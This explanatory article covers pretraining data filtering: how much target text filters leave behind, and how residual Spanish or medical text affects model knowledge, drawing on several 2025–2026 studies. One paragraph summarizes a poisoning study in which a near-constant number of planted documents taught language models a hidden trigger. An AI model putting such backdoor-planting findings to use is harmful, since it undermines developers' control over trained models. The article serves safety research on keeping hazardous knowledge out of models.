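# Curve shapes and safe residual levels in pretraining data filtering

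## What a dose-response experiment on filtered training data measures

Pretraining data filtering removes text on a subject from a language model's training corpus before training starts, to keep the model from learning that subject. Companies that build large models use it to keep out, among other things, knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Researchers usually study it on harmless stand-ins such as medicine, biology or Spanish. Some of the unwanted text always gets past the filter. A developer who wants to claim that a model does not know the subject, however that is defined, therefore has to find out how much a model learns from the text that remains, and whether there is some small amount from which it learns nothing.

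A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters over a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is a later, much shorter round of training on a narrower set of texts. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights can use it to teach the model something the developer left out.

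### How much text a filter leaves behind

The target text, often called the forget set, is the training text about the subject the developer wants to remove. A whole corpus is too large to read, so developers use a classifier, a smaller model that scores how likely each document is to be about the subject, and remove every document that scores above a threshold. Recall is the fraction of the target text that the classifier catches, and precision is the fraction of the removed text that is target text. Lowering the threshold raises recall but lowers precision.

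Precision and recall can trade off steeply. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, needed a nearly pure set of medical documents for their training method, so they set a high threshold, which gave 94% precision but only 51% recall. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a hazardous-biology classifier by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues that removed over 8% of the training data. It had 98% recall but 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was ordinary text.

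The missed share is one minus the recall, so 49% in the medical case and 2% in the biology case. The residual is the target text that remains in the corpus after filtering, and it follows from three factors:

residual = corpus size × share of target text in the corpus × missed share

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, labelled 0.22% of a web corpus as text on the programming language Rust. In a corpus of one trillion tokens, that would be 2.2 billion tokens, and a filter with 99% recall would leave 22 million of them. However, the two shares in the formula are estimates that depend on how documents are labelled. The model that labelled documents for Glarou and Jaggi had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.89 against their hand labels on 300 documents. That is good, but checking a claim of 99.9%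 recall would require much better labels.

When the target text is common, a filter that misses a small share of it can also leave much of the subject in place. Marosi and Antal filtered out chess games that contain a check, about 94% of games according to the constants in their formula, and replaced them with games from the same stream. A filter with 90% recall then lowers the density of checks only to about 66% of its old value, because most of the replacement games that get through also contain a check. Lowering it to 10% takes a recall of about 99.4%. For a subject that makes up less than 1% of the corpus, replacing the removed text has a negligible effect on the density that remains.

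### Dose and its units

A dose-response experiment trains several models on corpora with different residuals and measures each model's knowledge. The dose is the residual, or its share of the corpus, and the response is the measured knowledge. The method is persuasive because an effect that rises with the dose is hard to attribute to anything else. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) makes this point about a different problem in machine learning.

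Experimenters measure the dose in documents, in tokens or as a share of the corpus. Document and token counts can give different doses for the same corpus, because target text comes in pieces of very uneven size. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the 2019 model GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases. A count of French documents would have put that dose near zero.

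If a developer keeps the same filter and moves from 100 billion to one trillion tokens of the same mix, the residual's share of the corpus does not change, but the numbers of residual tokens and documents both rise tenfold. The filter works as well as before if knowledge depends on the share, but if knowledge depends on the count, the share of target content that the filter misses has to fall tenfold to get the same result.

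Experiments disagree on whether the effect of planted documents depends only on their number or also on the size of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that teach a model a hidden trigger, and found that about the same number of documents worked in corpora from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted book passages, biographies and test questions, and found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Part of the disagreement may come from model size. Souly and colleagues grew the model along with the corpus, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the bigger models may have made up for the dilution. Wei and colleagues compared models of equal size, and separately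 found that larger models memorize from fewer copies. The two studies also measured different outcomes, reaction to a trigger in the first and recall of planted text in the second.

### What counts as the response

The most common measure of the response is loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model reads "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80, the loss on that token is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. At a probability of 0.10, the loss is 2.30. Researchers average the loss over held-out text on the subject, so a model that knows the subject less well has a higher loss.

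Test scores are easier to interpret than loss but less sensitive. On four-option questions, a model without the knowledge gets 25% by guessing, the chance score. Rathi and Radford found that even the unfiltered versions of their smaller models were too weak on medical exam questions for the scores to show whether filtering had any effect, so they used the questions only on their largest models, which have 1.8 billion parameters. For the same reason, Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the text of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. But loss may not reflect what a model can do on a real task, as Shilov and colleagues concede.

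A response is hard to interpret without two reference models, both trained in the same way as the filtered model. The unfiltered baseline is trained on the full corpus, and the clean control on a corpus with, as far as anyone can check, no target text. The clean control may still have some of the target knowledge. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games in which no check ever occurs, and confirmed this by replaying the games by program. At the first check of a new game, these models still ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, against 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. The gap was wider on a harder test, which used pairs of boards on which the same two moves swap legality (65–78% against 93–97%). Without a clean control, someone who measured 66% on a badly filtered model might well have attributed to the residual what the model had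 learned from the rest of the games.

Runs that differ only in the training seed, which sets the random initial weights and often the order of the data, produce somewhat different models. Because of this variation, a test has a detection limit, the smallest difference from the clean control that it can reliably detect with a given number of runs.

Some experiments also measure how much fine-tuning on target text a filtered model needs to match the unfiltered baseline. Shilov and colleagues removed biology articles from a Wikipedia corpus, and their filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up. A model that had learned biology and then undergone unlearning needed 13 million. A test score can't substitute for this measurement. Among 207 runs by Marosi and Antal that started from models scoring near their floor on a withheld skill, the starting score correctly predicted which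 of two runs would need more fine-tuning 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Four shapes for the curve

K is the response, rescaled so that the clean control is 0 and the unfiltered baseline is 100. The missed share, m, is proportional to the residual for a fixed corpus. Four shapes for the curve of K against m appear in the literature or are natural candidates.

- Log-linear: K = a + b × log₁₀ m. Each tenfold cut in the residual takes away the same number of points, b. *Merlin* (2026), on removing duplicate text, credits Carlini and colleagues (2022) with finding this shape for the memorization of repeated passages.
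- Power law: K = c × m^α, with α above zero. Each tenfold cut divides the response by the same factor, 10^α.
- S-shaped: K = Kmax × m^h / (m^h + m₅₀^h). The response is half its maximum at m₅₀, levels off above it and dies away below it; h sets how steep the middle is.
- Flat, then rising: K = 0 up to some missed share m₀, and K = b × log₁₀(m/m₀) above it.

The first three are smooth curves, in which the response changes at every dose. The last is a threshold curve, in which the response stays at the clean control's level until the residual passes some amount. Only a threshold curve has a nonzero residual from which the model learns nothing.

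The table applies four curves to a hypothetical corpus with one billion tokens of target text. The log-linear curve is 100 + 20 log₁₀ m, the power law is 100 × m^0.3, the S-shaped curve has its half-way point at 1% and h = 1, and the threshold is at 0.1%.

| Residual (tokens) | Missed share | Log-linear | Power law | S-shaped | Flat, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
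| 100 million | 10% | 80 | 50 | 91 | 67 |
| 10 million | 1% | 60 | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 40 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | no value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A log-linear fit can only describe the range of doses tested. In the log-linear column, one more tenfold cut would bring the value to 0, and the next would put the model below the clean control. In the S-shaped column, an experimenter with a detection limit of 10 points would detect nothing at doses of 0.1% or lower and might report a threshold, though the curve has none.

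Researchers usually plot the dose on a logarithmic axis, which gives each tenfold step the same width. The clean control has no place on this axis because its dose is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Researchers draw it either as a horizontal line or at an arbitrary point to the left of the smallest dose, and in the second case the slope of the last segment is meaningless. The axis also makes a response proportional to the dose (a power law with α = 1), which would run 100, 10, 1, 0.1 down the table, look like a long flat stretch with a sudden rise at the end.

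Marosi and Antal derived a curve that mixes these behaviours. Their dose f is the fraction of a skill's training examples that stay in training. Their response is the log odds of doing the skill correctly, ln(p/(1−p)), and they compare models that predict the rest of the corpus equally well. If what the skill's own examples teach counts with weight f, and what the rest of the corpus teaches fills in with weight 1 − f, then relative to a fully trained model the log odds shift by

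ln[(f + τ)/(1 + τ)]

where τ is the contribution of the rest of the corpus, in units of what the skill's own examples add. For f well above τ the curve is nearly log-linear, and for f well below τ it is nearly flat. With τ = 0.015, about the value in their more advanced chess models, the shift is −2.18 at f = 10%, −3.70 at 1%, −4.15 at 0.1% and −4.21 at zero. So the last 0.1% of the examples moves the log odds by about 0.06, which is small but not nothing.

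For replies to check, the formula predicted the shifts of 15 small chess models to within about 0.04 with no fitted parameter. The same version missed by 0.26 to 1.7 on skills from Othello, molecular notation, nested brackets and web text, and each of those skills needed its own fitted constant.

### Filtering more strictly, or planting a known amount

One way to vary the dose is to move the filter's threshold. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on corpora from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The residual in this design is realistic because it is text that an actual classifier missed. But its amount is an estimate, and the kind of text changes with the amount, since classifiers tend to catch textbook cases and miss passing mentions and unusual documents. A strict filter also removes more ordinary text. Rathi and Radford found that their most aggressive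 filters lowered performance across the board, so part of a drop in medical performance can come from the model being worse overall.

The alternative starts from a clean corpus and adds a known amount of target text. Shilov and colleagues did this with Spanish, adding set numbers of tokens to a complete English corpus. Wei and colleagues first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the texts they meant to plant. They then randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and trained matching models without any of the planted texts. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used a model trained only on the base corpus to screen out book passages that model already knew, then trained models on 12 groups of 2,810 passages, repeated from 1 to 128 times. *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) varied the frequency of the planted knowledge while holding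 model size and training tokens fixed.

Planting texts in the training data sets their exact amount, and random assignment separates text that a model memorized from text that was easy to predict anyway. But many copies of one passage are a poor substitute for a thousand different documents on a subject. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized planted test questions but mostly got no better at unseen questions of the same kind. Timing also matters, because by the end of training their models had forgotten texts planted only in the first quarter. The base corpus may contain related text that no matching procedure finds, so a planted experiment needs a clean control as much as a filtered one does.

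A clean control is hard to make on ordinary web text because it requires a filter with perfect recall. Marosi and Antal got close by combining the two designs. Moving the threshold alone could bring the residual down to 10% of the original share for astronomy, 3% for Rust and 1% for Chinese. To go lower, they removed every document marked by their reference labels except a pseudo-random fraction of the size they wanted. At the low end of their web curves, the remaining target text is therefore a random sample, while at the high end it is whatever the classifier missed, so a bend near the changeover could come from the change of method rather than from the model.

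## Spanish left in a bilingual story corpus

Shilov and colleagues avoided the problem of the imperfect clean control by choosing target text they could label without error. Their corpus consists of children's stories in English and Spanish translations of them, and the Spanish is the target text. Because they know the language of every story, they can leave an exact share of the Spanish in the corpus, as if a filter had missed it, or train a clean control on a corpus with no Spanish stories.

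The English comes from TinyStories, a public set of synthetic stories in simple language, and amounts to 466 million tokens. Claude 3 Haiku translated all of it into Spanish, producing 718 million tokens. The Spanish has more tokens because the tokenizer fits English better and splits Spanish words into more pieces. Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model for one pass over this corpus. To imitate a filter, they deleted the Spanish stories it would have caught and trained for one pass over everything else. All these runs use the same English, so training is longer when more Spanish remains. The model that gets all of the Spanish trains on about 2.5 times as many tokens as the clean control.

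### The effect of missing 1%

Shilov and colleagues compare three filters throughout training.

| Filter | Missed share | Spanish tokens left | Spanish share of the corpus | Loss on held-out Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0 | 0% | Highest |
| 99% recall | 1% | 7.2 million | 1.5% | In between |
| None | 100% | 718 million | 61% | Lowest |

They plot these losses but don't list the values. They also test a wider range for the share of Spanish stories the filter misses, and find that the Spanish loss of plainly filtered models drops quickly once even a few of these stories stay in.

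A missed share of 1% here leaves a third as many tokens as in the Rust example, but they make up a share of the corpus about 700 times larger. The quick drop is weak evidence about a rare subject in a huge corpus if knowledge depends on the share of tokens, though the two cases are close if it depends on the count.

The losses in this comparison also include a calibration step. A model that has never seen Spanish can give Spanish word pieces a lower probability than a random guess over its 50,257-token vocabulary would, which puts its loss above ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8. To prevent such extreme values, Shilov and colleagues added one adjustable number per token to each finished model's output, then trained only these numbers on both languages, with a hundred times more weight on English. This gives even the clean control some information about which tokens are common in Spanish, so the 99% filter's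 lower loss probably reflects more than rough knowledge of which word pieces occur in the language.

### The masking method

The experiment was mainly meant to test selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering. This is a variant of gradient routing, which *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed as a way to control which part of a network learns from which data. Shilov and colleagues reserve one of each layer's 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 hidden units for Spanish. When the model trains on a story labeled as Spanish, the optimizer updates only the reserved part. On a quarter of the English stories, they switch the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other text, including any Spanish that the labels missed, trains the whole network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

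Missed Spanish could therefore still teach the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues found that much of the effect of missed text goes to the reserved part anyway, and called this absorption. They tested the method on a 28-million-parameter model, using every story that contained words such as "forest" or "tree" as the target text, and it beat data filtering when they labelled only some of those stories. Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for absorption. When they fed unlabelled Spanish stories to a trained model, the updates to the reserved part were much larger, relative to its size, than the updates from English stories.

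When 1% of the Spanish was missed, the masked model ended with almost the same Spanish loss as the clean control. But it was worse at English, performing about as well as the 99% filter's model did 80% of the way through training.

### Missed Spanish and wrongly removed English

Shilov and colleagues also varied recall together with the false-positive rate, the fraction of English stories that the classifier wrongly labels as Spanish. A plain filter discards everything labeled Spanish, so false positives leave less English to train on. For each combination, the researchers report the masked model's loss minus the filtered model's.

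On Spanish, the masked model had higher loss than the filtered model at most combinations, and filtering could match it only at perfect recall. The gap was especially wide at recalls of 40–80%. On English, the masked model was worse almost everywhere, but the difference shrank as the classifier got worse.

The gap between the two methods constrains the filtering curve, though it does not give the curve directly. Shilov and colleagues found that the masked model's Spanish loss barely moved as long as the labels missed no more than 20% of the Spanish. Over that range, the gap is therefore roughly how far the filtered model's loss has fallen below the clean control's. Since the gap is wide at 80% recall, the filtered model's loss must keep falling well past the first 1% instead of leveling off after its quick start.

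False positives also raise the share of Spanish in the filtered corpus. A filter that misses 10% of the Spanish leaves 72 million tokens, which is 13% of the corpus if all of the English stays. If the filter also removes half of the English, the same 72 million tokens make up 24%. Runs like these could in principle help separate the effect of the token count from the effect of the share, but the published differences don't separate either effect from the general damage of losing English text.

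### Turning a loss into a number of tokens

To measure how much the masked model learns from missed Spanish, Shilov and colleagues built a ruler out of ordinary models.

1. They train ordinary models on all of the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record the loss of each on held-out Spanish.
2. They measure the Spanish loss of the masked model.
3. They take the two ordinary models with the closest losses, draw a straight line between them, and read off the number of Spanish tokens that corresponds to the masked model's loss.
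4. They divide this number by the number of Spanish tokens that the masked model's labels missed. They call the ratio leakage.

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / missed Spanish tokens

In the example, the labels miss 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens. The masked model has the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage is 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067. To get the same loss by filtering, a developer could leave at most 0.13% of the Spanish in the corpus, a recall of 99.87%. Plain filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on the missed text.

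For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was missed. Models with 8 to 34 million parameters leaked more. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that masking works better in larger models. They contrast it with filtering, where it is disputed whether larger models need cleaner data.

Other researchers convert losses into token counts in similar ways. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) uses Arabic-only models trained on seven corpus sizes, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens, as a reference for how much Arabic alone would match a bilingual run with 200 million Arabic tokens. *ATLAS* (2025) compares how many tokens a bilingual and a monolingual model need to reach the same loss. In its results, the benefit of the second language rises with model size and falls with the number of tokens seen. A conversion from loss to Spanish tokens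 is therefore valid only for the model size and English corpus used to make it.

The ruler has a few weaknesses, which matter most at small doses. One is that it interpolates along a straight line between ordinary models. Suppose two ordinary models trained on 1 million and 10 million Spanish tokens have losses of 4.0 and 3.0, and loss falls linearly with the log of the token count between them. A masked model with a loss of 3.5 then matches an ordinary model trained on about 3.2 million Spanish tokens, but a straight line in tokens gives 5.5 million. The straight line gives too high a count whenever the curve is steep at first and flatter later, so the ruler would tend to overstate leakage.

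The masked model's weaker English has the opposite effect. A model that is worse at language in general will probably also have a higher Spanish loss, which the ruler converts into a lower estimate of its exposure to Spanish.

The ruler also uses uncalibrated losses, because Shilov and colleagues left out calibration to simplify comparisons between model sizes. The first Spanish tokens in an ordinary model's corpus therefore probably do some of what calibration would have done, by raising the probability of Spanish word pieces from almost nothing. Some of the curve's steepness near zero could come from this rather than from knowledge of Spanish.

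### Natural label errors in Wikipedia

In the Spanish runs, Shilov and colleagues chose how much Spanish the filter would miss. They also ran a test on English Wikipedia, where the filter misses text because real labels are imperfect. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens, 3.7% of them from biology articles. Wikipedia's own classifier scores each article on 64 topics, and they counted an article as biology only if biology scored highest. An article on a disease can therefore contain a lot of biology and still count as medicine.

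A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Shilov and colleagues measure the effect as a compute penalty, the percentage of its training compute that the unfiltered baseline could lose and still match the filtered model's loss. On biology, the penalty was 95% for the weak filter and 96% for the strict one, averaged over three runs. On the three neighbouring subjects, it was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. The number of tokens needed to relearn biology rose only from 85 million to 92 million. The biology in neighbouring articles therefore seems to have added little to what the model knew, although the rise in penalty from 95% to 96% cuts the equivalent baseline compute by a fifth, from 5% to 4%.

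The masked model's 99% penalty on biology is less certain. The conversion uses four baseline models of different sizes, and the smallest took about 1.8% of the largest one's compute, so a 99% penalty lies outside the range of the fit.

Nobody knows how much biology either filter left in the corpus, so the Wikipedia experiment's two results can't be placed on the Spanish curve.

### How far the Spanish result carries over

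Most filtering targets are subjects within one language, and a model can learn much of such a subject from other text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained 26-million-parameter models on English children's stories labeled with 48 topics. They measured knowledge by the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that the unfiltered baseline needed to reach the filtered model's loss. After perfect filtering, the compute ratio on stories about a deadline or time limit was still 0.65. Spanish has many tokens that the English stories don't contain, so a model trained without any Spanish would probably be much further from the unfiltered baseline, which would leave more room for residual Spanish to change the response. Rathi and Radford's label-noise experiment on medical text is a closer test of this effect.

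Roland and colleagues also provide one data point in which filtering missed half of the target text and had little effect. They trained 800-million-parameter models on general text plus four specialist subjects, including virology and cybersecurity, and left half of the data unlabelled. Plain filtering treats unlabelled text as ordinary text, so it kept the unlabelled target text. The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they should have lacked, against 0.60 for a masking method similar to that of Shilov and colleagues.

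The Spanish stories are also translations of English stories that stay in the corpus. A model that trains on them can learn Spanish, but hardly any new events or facts. A developer who filters text on pathogens wants to keep out facts and procedures, which may take more or fewer examples to learn than common words and grammar.

The missed stories are typical Spanish stories, whereas much of what a real classifier misses is atypical. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors among their open questions.

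Some evidence from larger corpora suggests that leftover foreign text has a similar effect. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) found that corpora described as English contain other languages. Even where these make up less than 1% of the text, they can amount to hundreds of millions of tokens. Models' performance in a language correlated strongly with the amount of that language in the corpus. But Blevins and Zettlemoyer used existing corpora, so they did not control the amount of foreign text and had no clean corpus for comparison. The corpora were also much larger than the story corpus, so even small shares of foreign text contained far more tokens than the 965,000 in the example.

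The models in the Spanish experiment are tiny, and the clean control's level changes with model size, so a curve from a 64-million-parameter model can't set the zero point for a larger one. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the compute ratio of the filtered models on removed subjects fell as size grew, although their larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. They suspect that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general features of language, which filtering doesn't remove.

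Shilov and colleagues also measured only loss, and did not test whether the models could write a correct Spanish sentence.

### The curve near zero

If the Spanish curve has a threshold, it lies below a missed share of 1%, or 7.2 million tokens, because the 99% filter already differs visibly from the perfect one. The reading of 965,000 tokens narrows this further, because a loss corresponds to a single dose only where the curve is not flat. Of the two ordinary models on either side of that reading, the one trained on more Spanish must therefore already have had a lower loss than the clean control, though the one trained on less may not have.

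The ruler has no data between the clean control and the smallest Spanish dose. A straight line across that gap assumes that every Spanish token has the same effect, and it would give the same readings whether the true curve was smooth or had a threshold there.

The masked model gives a rough idea of what happens in the gap. If its leakage at a missed share of 1% was also between 0.005 and 0.02, it learned as much from the 7.2 million missed tokens as an ordinary model would from 36,000 to 144,000 Spanish tokens. Its loss was almost the same as the clean control's, so an ordinary model trained on about 100,000 Spanish tokens (0.014% of the Spanish) may be hard to tell from one trained on none, although the two measurements treat calibration differently. A smooth curve would also come this close to the clean control at a small enough dose.

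Shilov and colleagues report averaging three runs for the Wikipedia experiment but don't say how many they used for the Spanish one, so its detection limit is unknown. Testing for a threshold would take several clean controls and several runs each at doses such as 10,000 and 100,000 tokens.

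## Medical text left in an educational web corpus

Spanish is easy to tell apart from English, and a model has few other places to learn it. Medicine is harder to filter because it turns up all over the web, often as a sentence or two in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford used it as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show them. They wanted to remove medicine while keeping closely related subjects such as biology.

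Their corpus is FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of a large public collection of web pages called FineWeb. In early experiments they used ordinary FineWeb, but even models with 1.8 billion parameters did poorly on medical tests, so filtering could not lower their scores much. They counted symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, drugs, human physiology and disease as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or general wellness, so even a model trained on perfectly filtered data would learn some facts about health.

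The models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Each trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio for this kind of training, so the largest trains on about 36 billion tokens. The study has no clean control.

### Filtering by document or by token

A document filter removes every page that a classifier scores as medical. A token filter scores each token in context and acts only on the medical ones. Rathi and Radford tried two versions of token filtering. Loss masking keeps the medical tokens in the model's input but excludes its predictions of them from the loss. Removal also excludes those predictions, and it replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

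They got the reference labels for training a token classifier from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable topics. They picked 600 medical features from an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B model. They labeled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong on it, then extended the label to neighboring tokens on which at least one was active. Labeling a whole corpus this way would take too much compute, so they trained a less compute-intensive classifier to imitate the labels. Its F1 score against them was 0.894 on web text.

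### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford measure knowledge mainly by the loss on medical tokens in biomedical articles from PubMed. They convert differences in loss into compute, much as Shilov and colleagues did with their compute penalty.

1. They train unfiltered models of several sizes and record the training compute and medical loss of each.
2. They plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the compute and join neighboring points with straight lines.
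3. They find the point on this line that has the same loss as the filtered model, and read off its compute.
4. The compute slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by that number.

A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute predicts medical text as well as the filtered model does. Measuring the slowdown on logarithmic axes avoids the bias in the Spanish experiment's measurements, which came from drawing straight lines between token counts.

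At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30× for document filtering and over 7,000× for token removal. The corresponding gaps in loss are much smaller, because loss falls as a small power of compute, with an exponent of 0.054 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and 0.050 in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). With an exponent of 0.05, a 30× slowdown corresponds to a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000× slowdown to a loss 56% higher. Measuring the loss 5% too high would therefore multiply the estimated slowdown by about 2.7. Both exponents come from general text, so the exponent for medical text may differ.

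Compute in this series grows roughly with the square of model size, because a model with twice as many parameters also trains on twice as much text. An unfiltered model that matches the largest document-filtered model on medical text would therefore have about 330 million parameters, and one that matches the token-filtered model would have about 22 million. The smallest model in the pretraining series has 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending the line beyond its last point. It is best taken as "more than several hundred".

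The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filter. To see why, write the unfiltered loss as B × C^(−b) and the filtered loss as A × C^(−a), where C is the compute. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models improve more slowly on medicine, so a is smaller than b. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

which rises with compute whenever a is smaller than b. With a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, for example, a hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the slowdown by 2.5, yet the filtered model's own medical loss falls by 17%. So a rising slowdown means that the filtered model is falling further behind, though it may still be learning more medicine than a smaller filtered model did.

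### How much each filter left

The two filters leave different amounts of medical text in the corpus, so their slowdowns could be two points on a dose-response curve if those amounts were known. For the document filter, the published counts give a lower bound on the share it misses. The token classifier labels more than one-tenth of the tokens as medical in 37% of documents, but the document filter removes only 18% of documents, so at least 19% of documents are above that threshold and stay in. If documents have similar lengths, the medical tokens in these documents make up at least 1.9% of the corpus. About half of the tokens in the removed documents are medical, which is another 9% of the corpus. The document filter therefore misses at least 1.9 / (1.9 + 9) = 17% of medical tokens, although its F1 score on whole documents is 0.94.

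The token filter's classifier missed at most 19% of the medical tokens in its test set, because an F1 of 0.894 requires a recall of at least 81%, even if precision is perfect.

These bounds don't settle how far apart the two doses are. The token filter probably misses well under 19%, and the document filter well over 17%. But the missed shares may well differ by only a factor of two or three, while the slowdowns differ by a factor of more than 200. Either the response is very steep in this range, or the two kinds of filter differ in more than the dose. For example, removal takes away medical words as context as well as prediction targets, so a model hardly ever practises using them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss is a somewhat unfair measure for loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss, and they also tested their largest models on questions.

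### Flipping labels at random

The most direct evidence on the shape of the curve comes from an experiment in which Rathi and Radford deliberately made their best classifier worse. They flipped each of its labels with a fixed probability r, so that some medical tokens were labeled ordinary and some ordinary tokens were labeled medical. For each r, they trained a series of models of up to 521 million parameters on the text that remained after filtering with these labels, and computed the slowdown.

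They plot the slowdown against the error rate of the labels. The unflipped classifier agrees with the reference labels on 89% of tokens, and a flip turns a right label into a wrong one or a wrong label into a right one. The error rate is therefore

1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r = 0.11 + 0.78 r

The slowdown followed a power law in this error rate. A small increase in error made filtering much less effective when the error was low, but changed little when it was high. The text doesn't give the exponent, but a made-up one shows the pattern. If the slowdown is 100 at an error rate of 11% and is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate, it is 25 at 22% and about 6 at 44%. Each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by four, but the first reduces it by 75 and the second by about 19.

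In terms of loss, this is the log-linear curve from the list of four shapes. If the unfiltered loss falls as the b power of compute, then the logarithm of the ratio between filtered and unfiltered loss is b times the logarithm of the slowdown. When the slowdown is k × ε^(−β), where ε is the error rate, this becomes

ln(filtered loss / unfiltered loss) = b × ln k − b × β × ln ε

so every tenfold cut in the error would add the same amount to the logarithm of the loss. Such a curve can't hold all the way down. At zero error it would give an infinite slowdown, but even a clean control can predict some medical text from its knowledge of English and biology, so its slowdown is finite. The curve has to flatten somewhere, and whether it does so gradually or at a threshold is exactly what the experiment can't show.

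The best classifier has an error rate of 11%, and flipping labels can only make it worse, so the experiment has no data between that classifier and the clean control. If the response stayed at the clean control's level until the error rate reached, say, 20%, the curve would be flat at its low end, but it is steepest there. Any threshold would therefore have to lie below the residual that the best classifier leaves, as the Spanish curve also suggested for a missed share of 1%.

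The 11% is uncertain because the reference labels contain mistakes. Rathi and Radford describe them as noisy and say that a good classifier would not match them perfectly. Some of the 11% will be tokens on which the classifier was right and the labels were wrong. Labels with a 50% error rate are no better than chance, so the useful range of error rates is only 11% to 50%, a factor of 4.5. It is hard to tell a power law from an S-shaped curve over such a short range.

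The other limit is that flips turn medical labels into non-medical ones and the reverse, so the horizontal axis measures more than the residual. The table shows the effect in a hypothetical corpus where 10% of tokens are medical and the classifier initially mislabels 11% of both medical and non-medical tokens.

| Flip rate | Error rate | Medical tokens left (share of original corpus) | Ordinary tokens lost (share of original corpus) | Medical share of what remains |
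|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 1.1% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9% | 17% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 27% | 2.7% | 24% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0% | 45% | 10% |

In this example, the error rate and the residual rise together, but for each additional medical token the filter lets through, it discards nine more ordinary ones. Losing ordinary text also raises the medical loss, which counteracts the effect of the extra medical text and could make the curve look flatter than it is, especially at the high end. A coin-toss filter would still produce some slowdown, since it discards half of the training signal.

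Random flips also spread the missed tokens evenly across medical topics, whereas a real classifier may miss most of one topic and catch nearly all of another.

### Removing more of the corpus

Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50% in two experiments. The first compared document and token filters on 521-million-parameter models, and the second used loss masking on a series of model sizes. At every setting, token filtering reached the same medical loss as document filtering with a lower loss on biology.

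In the series of model sizes, removing more tokens brought sufficiently large models closer to the goal of high medical loss and low loss on everything else. Rathi and Radford attribute this to aggressive filters removing nearly all of the medical text but only part of the rest, which leaves enough for a large model to learn other subjects.

They don't give the recall at each setting, so the sweep doesn't directly give a dose-response curve. Glarou and Jaggi report recall for their own document classifier on the same corpus. Their high threshold, with 94% precision and 51% recall, selected 5% of the corpus. When they removed the top 20%, recall rose to 99% and precision fell to 45%. Both cuts imply that about 9% of the corpus is medical (0.94 × 5% / 0.51 and 0.45 × 20% / 0.99).

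If so, a filter that removes only 3% of the corpus must miss at least two-thirds of the medical documents. At the other end of the sweep, removing four times as much text cut the missed share from 49% to 1%. Equal increases in the amount removed therefore change the dose by very different amounts, and most of the tenfold cuts in the residual happen over a small part of the sweep. Beyond that point, stricter filters mostly remove neighboring subjects such as biology, from which a model could also have learned some medicine. A rise in medical loss at the strict end can therefore come from removing either medical text or these neighboring subjects.

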